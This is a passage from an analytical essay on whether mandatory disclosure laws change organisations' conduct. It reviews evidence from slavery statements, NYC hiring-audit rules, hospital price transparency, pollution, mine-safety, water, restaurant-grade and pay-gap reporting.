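| TISCreport, 2019 | Organisations meeting the minimum criteria | 8.7% |
| Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2021 | Companies not complying | 40% |

The April 2018 figures are from Wallis's *UK Modern Slavery Act Non-Compliance UK Organisations a year overdue* (2018), and the lowest figure is from CEO Review's *2019 Modern Slavery Act update* (2019). Much of the spread could come from different definitions of compliance. A company that posts an unsigned statement counts as having filed under the 2018 measure but fails the stricter 2019 one. All the rates also depend on someone's list of which organisations the Act covers. TISCreport has a commercial interest, since it offers its members an AI system that audits their statements.

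In every count, at least a large minority of those covered ignored a duty they could have met with a signed page. The *Independent Review of the Modern Slavery Act* reports that businesses and campaigners both blamed the lack of enforcement, as well as confusion about what the law required. Confusion may explain a missing signature, but it is a less convincing explanation for publishing nothing year after year.

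Many of the statements companies did publish contained little. *How do we improve modern slavery reporting*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, describes research that found most of them fragmented, unfocused or too complicated. The longest were often padded with boilerplate. Osborne Clarke cites government data showing that just over half of the businesses with a duty to report included goals in their statements in 2024–25, down from more than three quarters in 2023.

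The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Modern Slavery Act Five Years of Reporting* (2021) assessed 16,000 statements and concluded that the vast majority of companies had made no significant improvement in their policies, practice or performance. The centre is a campaigning organisation that the Home Office had also hired to audit compliance. The evidence is strongest on policies, which companies describe in their statements, and weaker on practice, because a reader of statements can't see what happens in a supplier's factory. The analysis also had no comparison group, so it can't rule out that conditions would have got worse without the Act.

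Official attention didn't fix the problem either. In January 2018 the Anti-Slavery Commissioner, a public official who could not impose fines, wrote to 25 companies whose statements the centre had judged deficient. All were in the FTSE 100 index of Britain's largest listed firms. Herbert Smith Freehills' *UK Anti-Slavery Commissioner criticises business response to modern slavery* reports that the Commissioner was still complaining of "patchy" compliance later that year. However, the research that ICAEW describes found that FTSE 100 companies disclosed significantly more than others, while the next 250 companies differed much less from small ones. Public scrutiny may explain this if it improves statements and falls mostly on the most famous companies, but those companies also have larger legal departments.

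The government now wants to strengthen the duty. Linklaters' *ESG quick guide UK Modern Slavery Act 2015 modern slavery statements*, updated in July 2026, describes a bill that would specify what statements must contain and introduce financial penalties.

### Hiring algorithms and the missing denominator

TISCreport had a list of organisations that should have published a statement. Such a list is much harder to draw up for New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the law bars an employer from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice. The city can impose penalties starting at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

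Suppose a researcher visits the websites of 100 employers and finds ten audits. If none of the other 90 employers use the software the law covers, compliance is perfect. If ten of them use it, compliance is 50 percent, and if all of them do, it is 10 percent. The websites look the same in all three cases. The researcher therefore can't calculate a compliance rate from the number of audits without also knowing which employers use the software, and an employer that wants to avoid the law has a reason not to say.

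The city's own inspectors had this difficulty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. According to a notice from his office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had trouble identifying violations, particularly when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit.

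RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found 17 potential cases that the department had missed. A low number of recorded violations is therefore poor evidence of compliance. Fewer than 17 companies may have broken the law, because the cases were only potential violations and one company might account for several. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called the enforcement "ineffective".

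The department also relied heavily on others to bring it cases. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list limited proactive enforcement and inconsistent handling of complaints among the audit's findings. Complaints work badly for this law because an applicant who receives no notice usually doesn't know that software screened her application, so she doesn't know to complain. An employer that gives no notice therefore also makes the department less likely to find out.

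Clinical trials show that a legislature can avoid much of this problem. Sponsors must enter the facts that determine whether a trial is covered, such as its type and completion date, in the public registry, and they are legally responsible for keeping those entries accurate. DeVito and colleagues could therefore test every trial against the rule except some borderline ones, such as those whose status depended on a commercially confidential field. Anyone with the data can identify sponsors that failed to report when required.

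### Hospital prices before and after the fines went up

Unlike New York's employers, American hospitals can't plausibly claim that it's unclear whether the rule applies to them. Since 2021 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes, has required hospitals to post their prices online, including those they negotiate with private insurers. In the first year, hospitals that didn't comply risked a fine of $300 a day, whatever their size. In January 2022 the maximum fine became $10 per bed per day, with a floor of $300 a day and a ceiling of $5,500 a day, or about $2 million a year.

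Kong and Ji (2023), in *Provision of Hospital Price Information After Increases in Financial Penalties*, checked the websites of 4,377 hospitals at the end of each year. The share with a file of negotiated prices rose from 70.4 percent to 87.7 percent, but the larger fines did not necessarily cause the full increase of 17 percentage points.

The new schedule of fines shows why that conclusion would be wrong. The fine did not change for hospitals with 30 beds or fewer. It rose with each bed from 31 to 550, and all larger hospitals faced the same fine. If the size of the fine matters, compliance should have improved more in hospitals with more beds, but only between those two thresholds. Kong and Ji found this pattern. They also found no clear relation between bed numbers in that range and compliance in 2021, before the fines changed, which makes it less likely that some other advantage of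 larger hospitals explains the pattern.

They estimate that an extra $500,000 in potential fines was associated with a 2.9 percentage point rise in compliance. The average increase in the potential fine, about $401,000 a year, accounts for only 13 percent of the overall improvement, or a little over 2 of the 17 points. According to the same model, compliance would have risen by about 15 points at a hospital whose potential fine hadn't changed.

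Some of those 15 points may reflect the extra year hospitals had to assemble the data, and some may reflect fear of enforcement. Proskauer's *Health Care Providers on Alert* reports that CMS imposed its first fines in June 2022, of $883,180 and $214,320, on two hospitals in Georgia. A manager at a hospital with 20 beds could have read about them and decided that CMS was serious, even though her own maximum fine hadn't changed. Kong and Ji's method compares hospitals by the size of their potential fines, so it can't detect a change in the perceived risk of being fined if that change affects all hospitals. The 13 percent is therefore an estimate of the effect of larger fines, and the effect of enforcement as a whole may have been greater.

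CMS also used the lower levels of the enforcement pyramid much more than the FDA did. According to CMS (2023), a hospital first gets a warning notice and 90 days to correct the problem. If it doesn't, it must submit a corrective action plan within 45 days. Fines come after that. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 1,287 enforcement actions from 2021 to 2023 but fines on only 14 hospitals. The two hospitals in Georgia came into full compliance soon after their fines, according to HFMA's *Healthcare Price Transparency News*.

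Others have reported much lower compliance. Gul, Sharbaugh and colleagues (2023), in *Large Variations in the Prices of Urologic Procedures at Academic Medical Centers*, judged only 29 percent of 153 academic hospitals compliant a year after the rule took effect. CMS reviewed 235 hospitals in 2021 and found that 30 percent had posted a data file that met its criteria, according to RevCycleIntelligence's *CMS Eyes Stricter Enforcement of Hospital Price Transparency Compliance*. Kong and Ji counted any file with negotiated prices and ignored the rule's other requirements, such as the correct format and a tool for patients to look up prices.

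Kong and Ji also point out that counting errors mostly understate compliance. A researcher who finds a price file knows that the hospital posted one, but a researcher who finds nothing may have missed a link. Some hospitals may want people to miss it. They can "quasi-comply" by posting prices where few people will find them, which might satisfy the regulator without informing competitors or patients, and would still be a success in a count of filings. CMS may also miss other defects, since GAO found that the agency had no assurance that the posted prices were complete and accurate.

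The rule was written partly for patients, but they seldom look up prices. In a national survey reported in *Public Awareness and Use of Price Transparency*, fewer than 20 percent of respondents had looked up the price of a medical service before a visit. Insurers and employers may read the files more closely. Nearly nine in ten hospitals had posted prices by the end of 2022, so most hospitals will evidently post them even if few members of the public read them.

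A hospital's failure to publish its prices does not always mean that they are high, contrary to the unravelling argument. *Price Transparency Compliance Among Hospitals Caring for Disadvantaged Populations* looked at ten cancer procedures and found that hospitals that published their prices often charged higher facility fees than those that didn't. Hospitals serving poorer populations complied less. That would fit a shortage of staff and technology better than a wish to hide high prices. Kong and Ji, however, doubt that resources explain much, because 82 percent of the smallest hospitals had complied by 2022.

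### Filing rates side by side

| Duty | Penalty on paper | Its use | Count | Share that filed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US trial results | Over $10,000 a day per trial | No fines | DeVito and colleagues: 4,209 trials, 2019 | 41% on time, 64% ever |
| UK slavery statements | Court order | Apparently never | Wallis: 18,939 organisations, 2018 | 49% |
| New York hiring audits | From $500 | Weak enforcement | RiskTemplate: 32 companies, 2025 | Unknown |
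| US hospital prices, 2021 | $300 a day | No fines yet | Kong and Ji: 4,377 hospitals | 70% |
| US hospital prices, 2022 | $300 to $5,500 a day | Two hospitals fined | Kong and Ji: the same hospitals | 88% |

Where researchers measured a rate, about half or more of the organisations eventually filed without any fines. The size of the penalty on paper does not reliably predict the share that file. Trial sponsors faced a far larger daily fine than hospitals did in 2021, yet a smaller share of them filed. Compliance with the two unenforced laws showed no sign of gradual improvement over the months researchers tracked it. Filing was highest under the rule whose regulator sent many warnings and followed a few of them with fines.

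These five rows can't establish what causes the differences in compliance. Hospitals are easier to identify than New York employers that use hiring software, and the work of filing differs a lot between the laws. Among these counts, only Kong and Ji's comparison separates the effect of a penalty from other changes over time, and they found that larger fines had a real but small effect.

How much a filing rate reveals about conduct also depends on the law. Nobody can infer from a slavery statement that fewer people are working under coercion, and a hospital can post its prices and leave them as they are. With clinical trials the gap is narrower, because withholding results is itself the conduct that the law targets. Even then the posted results may be unreliable. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*,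 examined late-stage trials published in leading journals and found that 74 percent had at least one discrepancy between the registry and the article. (A discrepancy doesn't reveal which of the two is wrong.)

One group of trials is an exception to this pattern. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) covers trials behind the approval of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Sponsors had posted results for only 10 of the 101 trials that predated the Act's requirements, but for all 41 that were subject to them. Fines can't explain the difference, since the FDA hadn't imposed any.

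These sponsors were in an unusual position, though, because they were asking the FDA to approve a drug and the agency was already examining their trials. The FDA could easily have noticed a missing report, and the sponsors had good reason not to displease it. They posted 32 of the 41 sets of results within 30 days of approval. They may also have had less to fear from publishing once the drug was approved.

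Publication practices also seem to have changed. Before the Act, 10 of the 29 trials with unfavourable or unclear results never appeared in a journal, and another 7 appeared with a misleading interpretation. After the Act, all six such trials were published, one with a misleading interpretation. Six trials are too few to support a strong conclusion, and there was no comparison group, but the change is in the direction Congress wanted.

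## Natural experiments that change who sees the information

Researchers can't tell whether readers matter by counting filings, because a price file that nobody opens counts the same as one that every insurer studies. Instead, they look for cases in which the facts, or the duty to report them, were much the same but the readers, or their power over the organisation, differed. Legislatures create such cases by accident when they apply a rule only to companies with registered securities, or only to water suppliers above a certain size.

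### Share prices and the Toxic Release Inventory

The Toxic Release Inventory is the best-known disclosure programme in this literature and one of the hardest to draw conclusions from. The public first saw its figures in 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, used an event study to measure how investors reacted. In an event study, the researcher estimates how a company's shares usually move with the market and attributes any unusual movement on the day of an announcement to the news. If a share normally tracks the market exactly, and it falls 0.3 percent on a day when the market rises 0.5 percent, its "abnormal return" is −0.8 percent. Hamilton found that companies reporting releases had negative abnormal returns when the data came out.

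So at least one outside audience was paying attention. In *Information As Regulation*, Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most on the day of publication later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industry.

Price falls aren't random, though. Investors may have sold the companies with the most obvious waste to cut, or the ones they expected new pollution laws to hit, and those companies might have cut emissions regardless of their share price. A company with an unusually bad first year would also tend to look better later. The whole industry was already under pressure too, since Congress created the Inventory after the chemical plant disaster in Bhopal, India, as The Regulatory Review's *When does requiring companies to reveal their pollution affect their behavior?* recounts. Bui notes in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for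 Regulating Environmental Emissions* that the existing literature is mainly event studies of share prices, which are better at detecting a reaction than at showing what the company did next.

Homebuyers reacted as well as investors. After the reporting rules changed in 1998 and newspapers covered the new figures, sale prices fell for homes within half a mile of the largest reported polluters. The neighbours bore this loss and could not pass it on to the plants. Newspapers may have had more influence where their readers were also customers. From 1996 to 2009, plants with more newspapers based nearby had lower toxic emissions, but only in industries that make consumer goods.

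Most of this evidence on emissions also relies on figures the factories reported themselves. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported air emissions with concentrations measured by Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) monitors. The large drops in reported emissions did not always appear in the EPA's measurements.

They also tested the reports against Benford's law. In many sets of numbers that span a wide range, about 30 percent of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with a 9, but people who guess or invent figures rarely reproduce this pattern. Later tests of this kind have been more reassuring. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014) describes better reporting for lead, and the Inventory's data on releases and disposal as a whole fit Benford's law well enough to make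 widespread manipulation unlikely.

Honest reports can mislead too, because a factory has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a certain amount. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, studied this problem with data from Massachusetts. For example, if the threshold were 10,000 pounds, a plant that used 10,100 pounds of solvent and released 4,000 would have to report. If it used 9,900 pounds the next year and released 3,900, it would no longer have to report, so the public record would show its releases falling from 4,000 pounds to zero when they had fallen by only 100.

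According to EPA's *TRI Data Quality*, the agency also checks Inventory reports for errors and can take enforcement action against facilities that don't comply. Factories therefore faced both a penalty for not filing and an audience for what they filed, and the national decline in releases can't show how much each contributed.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

Mine safety offers a much better comparison because the citations that federal inspectors issued to mines were already public when the new disclosure duty began. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports. Other mine owners had no such duty.

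Christensen, Liu and colleagues (2016) compared the two groups' mines before and after the change. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* summarises the working paper's results for 151 registered owners. Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 percent relative to other mines, and injuries fell by 13 percent. Labour productivity also fell. Extra safety work would slow mining in a way that hiding injuries would not, so it is less likely that registered owners had merely become better at hiding them.

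Investors were probably the new readers who mattered. An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that companies lost an average of 0.39 percent of their value when they disclosed an "imminent danger" order, which inspectors issue when miners are at immediate risk. Christensen and his co-authors also examined mutual funds' holdings and concluded that greater awareness of safety was a likely explanation for the improvement.

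But Dodd-Frank changed more than who saw the safety records. Companies are responsible under securities law for what they put in their financial reports, so senior executives and their lawyers had a new reason to look at the safety records even if no investor did. A mine disaster may also have inflated the estimate. An explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010, three months before Dodd-Frank became law. Massey was a listed company, so any extra pressure after the explosion may have fallen mostly on other listed companies. Still, I know of few cleaner tests than giving the same records a new audience.

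### Drinking-water reports by newspaper, post and web

Tap water tests readers who have no obvious power over the organisation. Under 1996 amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act, American water suppliers must produce an annual report that lists any violations of the drinking-water standards. How many customers are likely to see it depends on the supplier's size:

| Customers served | How the supplier must share the report | Suppliers |
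| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 500 | On request | 25,847 |
| 501 to 9,999 | In a public place, such as a local newspaper | 16,906 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | By post | 3,732 |
| 100,000 or more | By post and online | 415 |

Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, followed 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the larger suppliers, which had to mail the report to customers, reduced their total violations by 30 to 44 percent. The Transparency Policy Project reports their estimate for severe health violations as a 40 to 57 percent reduction. But Massachusetts had too few suppliers of each size to separate the effect of mailing the report from that of publishing it some other way.

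Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the exercise nationwide with the 46,900 suppliers in the table, for 1990 to 2001. They matched each supplier above a size threshold with one below it that was in the same region and had a similar record of violations. Having to publish their reports reduced suppliers' health violations by about a third. Among 100 such suppliers, that would mean roughly 8 violations a year instead of 12.

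Mailing the report to customers had no reliable extra effect. When Baker and his co-authors tested each threshold separately, online posting seemed to reduce violations and mailing didn't. The results reversed when they put all three thresholds in one model.

This is hard to explain if readers force the change. Nearly all these suppliers are local monopolies, and drinking accounts for perhaps 3 percent of household water use, so a supplier would sell only slightly less water if all its customers switched to bottled water. If customers were instead complaining to local politicians, one might expect a bigger response where residents are richer, better educated or more politically sympathetic. The study found no consistent sign of that, although its data on residents covered whole counties rather than the areas that suppliers serve.

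Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that suppliers learned how to prevent violations. Suppliers already knew about their violations, because they had been reporting them to the EPA for years, so any learning must have been about prevention. But the comparison group poses a problem for this explanation, because the paper's introduction says that even the smallest suppliers had to prepare a report (a later passage says they didn't). If preparing the report taught managers something, managers at small suppliers should have learned it too. The one-third reduction would then be the effect of publishing a report that suppliers had to write anyway, which suggests that public visibility did matter.

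The dates fit that reading. Violations were already lower in 1998, before customers could read the first reports, which came out in July 1999. Managers may have acted because they knew the reports would include 1998's violations. But the effect lasted through 2001, and the fear of being watched should fade if nobody reacts. Three or four years may be too short for it to fade, or suppliers may have bought better treatment equipment, which would keep working even if the fear faded.

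The estimate has weak points. In the raw averages, over a third of the gap between the two groups comes from violations rising among small suppliers rather than falling among larger ones. The effect also disappears in one check that excludes suppliers with more than 10,000 customers and controls flexibly for size. Suppliers can sometimes avoid recording a violation by choosing when and how to sample, as earlier research in Massachusetts found. In the study's favour, tests using false start dates for the disclosure rule, from 1994 to 1997, showed no effect, so the two groups do not seem to have been drifting apart beforehand.

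### Restaurant grades and a salmonella outbreak

Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades became the standard example of disclosure that works, including in *Full Disclosure*, because diners, unlike water customers, can choose another restaurant. In 2003 the economists Jin and Leslie reported that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. They also found that an A in the window increased a restaurant's revenue by about 5 percent, whereas inspection scores had previously made no difference to revenue. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness, they found, fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of California.

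The last result was the most influential, because it seemed to show that disclosure had made people healthier. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) identified debates over whether to adopt grading and found that officials and commentators cited the result in 61 percent of them. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have adopted grades since the result was published.

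Ho and his co-authors came to challenge it through their work on a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and King County. They wanted to use hospital admissions as the outcome, but calculated that admissions vary so much from year to year that even a 20 percent fall would be hard to detect. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and collected decades of records of reported illness.

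The longer records contained one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It hit the south of the state in the mid-1990s, apparently mostly because of contaminated eggs from a single large ranch, and was dying down just as Los Angeles introduced its grades in January 1998. Neighbouring Orange County had no restaurant grades at all. These are the reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people:

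| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, but the north of the state had no such outbreak to recover from. Their data also began in 1995, after most of the rise. When Ho and his co-authors ran the original model as if the other southern counties had adopted grades in 1998, it showed an equally large effect there, even though those counties had not done so.

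The model's second fault was that it allowed foodborne and other digestive admissions to follow separate trends in Los Angeles, but only a single shared trend elsewhere. Jin and Leslie had included other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as an additional comparison because dirty kitchens don't cause them. In the rest of Southern California, foodborne admissions fell by about 17 percent and other digestive admissions rose by about 9 percent, almost exactly as in Los Angeles. The model combined these two changes into a fall of about 5 percent, so Los Angeles seemed to have an exceptional fall in foodborne illness and an exceptional rise in other digestive disorders, and the model attributed the gap to grading. With separate trends in both places, the estimated effect is about zero.

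In a published reply defending their finding, Jin and Leslie (2019) showed that the decline in Los Angeles is still pronounced when compared with central and northern California, but conceded that it is insignificant when compared with the rest of southern California. One possible explanation is that the Los Angeles rule also improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Ho and his co-authors tested for such spillovers and found no significant effect, and the rule, which began in 1998, can't explain why illness in Orange County had been falling since 1995.

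Grades may still affect health. By a rough calculation from the published standard error, the corrected comparison with Southern California is compatible with anything from an 18 percent fall in admissions to a 22 percent rise. Ho and colleagues acknowledge in an earlier version of the paper that sound designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects. The best-known evidence that disclosure improved public health is therefore unreliable, and these data can't replace it.

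The re-analysis did not challenge the findings on scores and revenue. The revenue finding is good evidence that diners read the grades and acted on them. Higher scores are weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens, because inspectors award them and may become more generous when a grade affects a restaurant's income. The Transparency Policy Project describes other research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent inspectors in New York.

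San Francisco later made existing scores easier to see by putting them on Yelp. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that this reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to others. A prominent warning on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to earn a second one. This is some evidence that restaurants changed their conduct, although it too depends on inspectors' scores.

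### California's supply-chain law

Every duty discussed so far came with some means of enforcement, and most carried fines. California's Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010 has much weaker enforcement. It requires large retailers and manufacturers to disclose what they do, if anything, to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their supply chains. The Act sets no fine, and its only remedy is that the state's attorney general can seek a court order requiring a company to make the disclosure. As with the later British law on slavery statements, a company can comply by admitting that it does nothing.

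In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Nonfinancial Disclosure*, Guoman She compared companies covered by the Act with others and found that the Act led covered companies to check their suppliers more thoroughly and improved the suppliers' human rights performance. Both effects were stronger for companies under greater pressure from campaign groups and socially conscious shareholders. A Boston College research brief, apparently about the same study, describes a sample of 1,500 companies from 2005 to 2016.

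If these results are right, an audience can change companies' conduct even with almost no coercion behind the duty to disclose. The difference between companies under more and less pressure is especially useful evidence, because the Act's remedy was the same for all of them. But campaigners tend to target famous brands, which have more to lose from any scandal and may have been improving their supply chains for other reasons. Outsiders also learn about a company's checks on its suppliers largely from the company, so a measure of those checks can rise when the company just describes them more fully. The improvement among suppliers is harder to explain this way.

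Birkey, Guidry and colleagues (2016) studied 105 retailers subject to the Act and judged their disclosures to be more symbolic than substantive. Investors had nevertheless taken the law seriously. Share prices fell when it passed, and fell further for larger companies and for sellers of clothing and shoes, whose supply chains carry more risk.

Both studies can be right. A bland statement may still give a campaigner something to quote or prompt a shareholder to ask what lies behind it. Companies may also respond in ways that their statements don't show. Those covered by the Act acquired more of their suppliers and outsourced less, again mainly where campaigners, consumers or shareholders were pressing them. The campaigners' discouraging review of British slavery statements had no comparison group, so it could not have detected the kind of effect that She estimates.

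### What the readers could do to the organisation

The estimated improvements were not largest where readers had the most power to punish. Violations fell by about 33 percent among water suppliers, whose customers can do almost nothing in response, while citations and injuries fell by 11 to 13 percent at mines, whose owners' shares investors can sell within minutes. These percentages measure different things, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it does count against the simple explanation that organisations improve because readers can punish them.

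A better explanation may be that the disclosed conduct was already illegal. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* argues that persuasion and economic pressure do not drive changes in environmental behaviour, and that disclosure rules show the most promise when they work through legal mechanisms. The water and mining studies fit this argument fairly well. In both, the disclosures revealed violations of other binding rules, and a manager who sees those violations published may worry more about the regulator than about readers. Most of the releases in the Toxic Release Inventory were lawful, and the evidence that conduct changed in that case is much weaker.

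California's supply-chain law is the main exception, since it does not regulate how suppliers treat their workers. Its audience was persistent, and the companies it targeted cared about their reputations. Campaign groups could embarrass a clothing brand repeatedly, and shareholders could raise the matter with its directors. The effect was weaker where nobody applied such pressure, which is discouraging for a disclosure duty with neither penalties nor readers. None of these studies examined such a duty, however, since even the smallest water suppliers had to give their report to anyone who asked.

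## Natural experiments in which few outsiders look

Pay reports that stay inside the firm are a closer example of mandatory disclosure without readers. According to Seré and Valero, 21 of the 38 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, have pay transparency rules for private employers. These rules require employers to compare women's pay with men's but differ in who may see the results, so comparing them can help show whether confidential figures change conduct as much as published ones.

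### Pay reports in Austria, Denmark and Britain

Austria's 2011 law is the most secretive. Every two years, firms above a size threshold must report the number of men and women in each occupational group and their average or median pay. Employees can read the report through their works council, or in the break room if there is no council, but nobody may share its contents with outsiders. A firm that doesn't compile a report risks a fine and a court order. *Does Pay Transparency Affect the Gender Wage Gap?* (Gulyas, Seitz and Sinha, 2023) cites surveys showing near-universal compliance, though the surveys weren't representative.

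The threshold came down in steps, from 1,000 employees in 2011 to 150 in 2014. Gulyas and his co-authors used the last step as a natural experiment, comparing firms of 150 to 225 employees with firms of 75 to 149 in social security records on 1.2 million workers. The gender pay gap did not narrow, and they could rule out with 95 percent confidence that the law had narrowed it by more than 0.4 percentage points. *The Austrian Pay Transparency Law and the Gender Wage Gap* (Böheim and Gust, 2021) used a different method and also found no overall effect, although in larger firms newly hired women's pay rose more than newly hired men's.

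Danish firms don't have to share their pay statistics with outsiders either. A law passed in June 2006 requires firms with at least 35 employees to give the statistics to employee representatives. *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues, 2019) compared firms of 35 to 50 employees with firms of 20 to 34, from 2003 to 2008. Men's pay grew 1.7 percentage points more slowly in the larger firms, and women's pay hardly changed. The gap therefore narrowed by about 2 points, or 13 percent of the gap that remained after accounting for occupation, age, experience, education and number of children.

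Since 2018, British employers with at least 250 employees have had to publish their gender pay gaps on their own websites and on a government portal, according to the American Economic Association. Blundell, Duchini and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pay transparency and gender equality* that this closed 19 percent of the gap, again by slowing the growth of men's pay. WageIndicator's *Gender pay gap reporting narrows the gap* (2021) gives the narrowing in an earlier version of the research as 1.6 percent, which probably means percentage points.

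| | Austria | Denmark | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can read the figures | Employees and their representatives | Employees, through their representatives | Anyone, employer by employer |
| Penalty for not reporting | Fine and court order | Fine, but no known case | Available, unused in the first years |
| Effect on the gap | None found; at most 0.4 points | Down about 2 points | Down 19 percent, probably 1.6 points |
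| How it closed | It didn't | Men's pay grew more slowly | Men's pay grew more slowly |

Women's average pay did not clearly rise in any of the three countries. An employer can narrow a pay gap by raising women's pay or by holding down men's. Suppose men at a firm average £40,000 and women £36,000, a gap of 10 percent. To cut the gap to 8 percent, the firm could raise women's average pay by £800, or it could save money by letting men's average end up about £870 lower than it would otherwise have been. Whether narrowing the gap the second way counts as success depends on the law's aim. Austria's government wanted to raise women's pay and thereby narrow the gap, and by that standard the Danish and British laws failed too.

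### Why Denmark's gap narrowed and Austria's didn't

Neither country makes firms publish, so publicity can't explain the difference. The strictness of the rules can't explain it either, since Gulyas and his co-authors consider the Austrian law stricter.

Statistical noise could explain some of the disagreement. The main Danish estimate is a narrowing of 1.95 points with a standard error of 0.52, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 3.0 points. A stricter version, which removes anything that affected a whole firm's pay in a given year, gives 1.5 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 2.5. That lower bound is about the same as the highest value the Austrian data allow. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement, but the true Danish effect could be a good deal smaller than the headline figure. Employees in the Danish firms covered by the law also worked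 fewer hours after it, and the gap in hourly pay narrowed by only 1.3 points. The Austrian records don't include hours, so nobody can make the same adjustment there.

A second possibility is that Danish managers had larger pay gaps to discover. Gulyas and his co-authors suggest that the gap between Austrian men and women in the same job at the same firm may have been too small to prompt anyone to renegotiate. They cite an estimate of 7.2 percent for Austria as a whole, adjusted for occupation and other differences. The adjusted gap in the Danish firms was 15.4 percent, although the adjustments were different. In Denmark, men's pay growth also slowed most in the firms that started with the widest gaps. This would be expected if the figures themselves prompted the change, but firms with wide gaps also had more reason to fear complaints.

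The timing makes it hard to attribute the change to the statistics themselves. Men's pay in the Danish firms was already 0.9 points behind in 2006, but the law took effect only in January 2007. The first statistics had to cover twelve months starting no later than that January, so a firm could have waited until about the end of 2007 to compile them. Managers may have calculated their gaps early. They may also have reacted to politics, since the governing party had promised the law during the February 2005 election campaign and put a bill before parliament that December. Bennedsen and colleagues acknowledge that firms may have narrowed their gaps because they expected further equal-pay laws, which would be a case of the background threat of law.

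It is also unclear how many of these firms had to report. The law required statistics only for occupations in which the firm employed at least ten men and ten women, and a firm with 40 employees may well have no such occupation. But many firms reported without meeting this condition, including 35 percent of those that reported through Denmark's largest employers' association. Bennedsen and his co-authors therefore treat every firm above 35 employees as covered. That is reasonable if most of these firms reported anyway, but they have no record of which ones did.

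In the Danish National Research Foundation's *Transparency in wage statistics enlarge equality in wage between men and women*, Bennedsen says the effect appeared even among firms that did not have to produce the statistics. He offers this as a sign of how well transparency works. But the public debate, or the prospect of more legislation, could equally have changed pay without any report.

Something did change at the 35-employee threshold. When Bennedsen and his co-authors repeated the calculation with false thresholds, the average effect was close to zero. But since 1986, Danish firms above that size have also had to run a council of managers and staff. A national debate about equal pay might have had more influence in firms where managers and staff already had a place to discuss it, even without the statistics. The study's method removes any constant effect of the councils, but it can't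 remove a new effect that began with the campaign.

The Austrian case has fewer complications, and its result is discouraging. Pay, measured from social security records, didn't change, even for employees who had been with the firm long enough to see a report and act on it. Firms compiled the reports, and in one survey they did so with the works council in 54 percent of cases. Of the works councils surveyed, 71 percent found the reports informative, and 80 percent of representatives said their employer was open to measures against the pay gap. The survey respondents were self-selected, so their answers may make employers look better than they were.

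The reports' one measurable effect was to reduce the share of workers leaving their jobs each year by 1.1 percentage points, or about 9 percent, among men and women alike. Gulyas and his co-authors tentatively interpret this as a sign that the reports relieved suspicions of unfair pay. If they are right, employees were an attentive audience, and what they read made them less inclined to press their employer. Disclosure can reassure readers, although its supporters usually assume that readers will be angrier than they expected to be.

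Because Austria's pay reports are confidential, women looking for jobs also can't use them to find better-paying firms. Men tend to work at better-paying firms than women do, which accounts for about 10 points of the unadjusted pay gap. A separate Austrian rule requires employers to state wages in job adverts. Winter-Ebmer and his co-authors studied that rule, found that men's earnings stayed largely constant, and concluded that their results support more transparency towards outsiders.

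### What publication added in Britain

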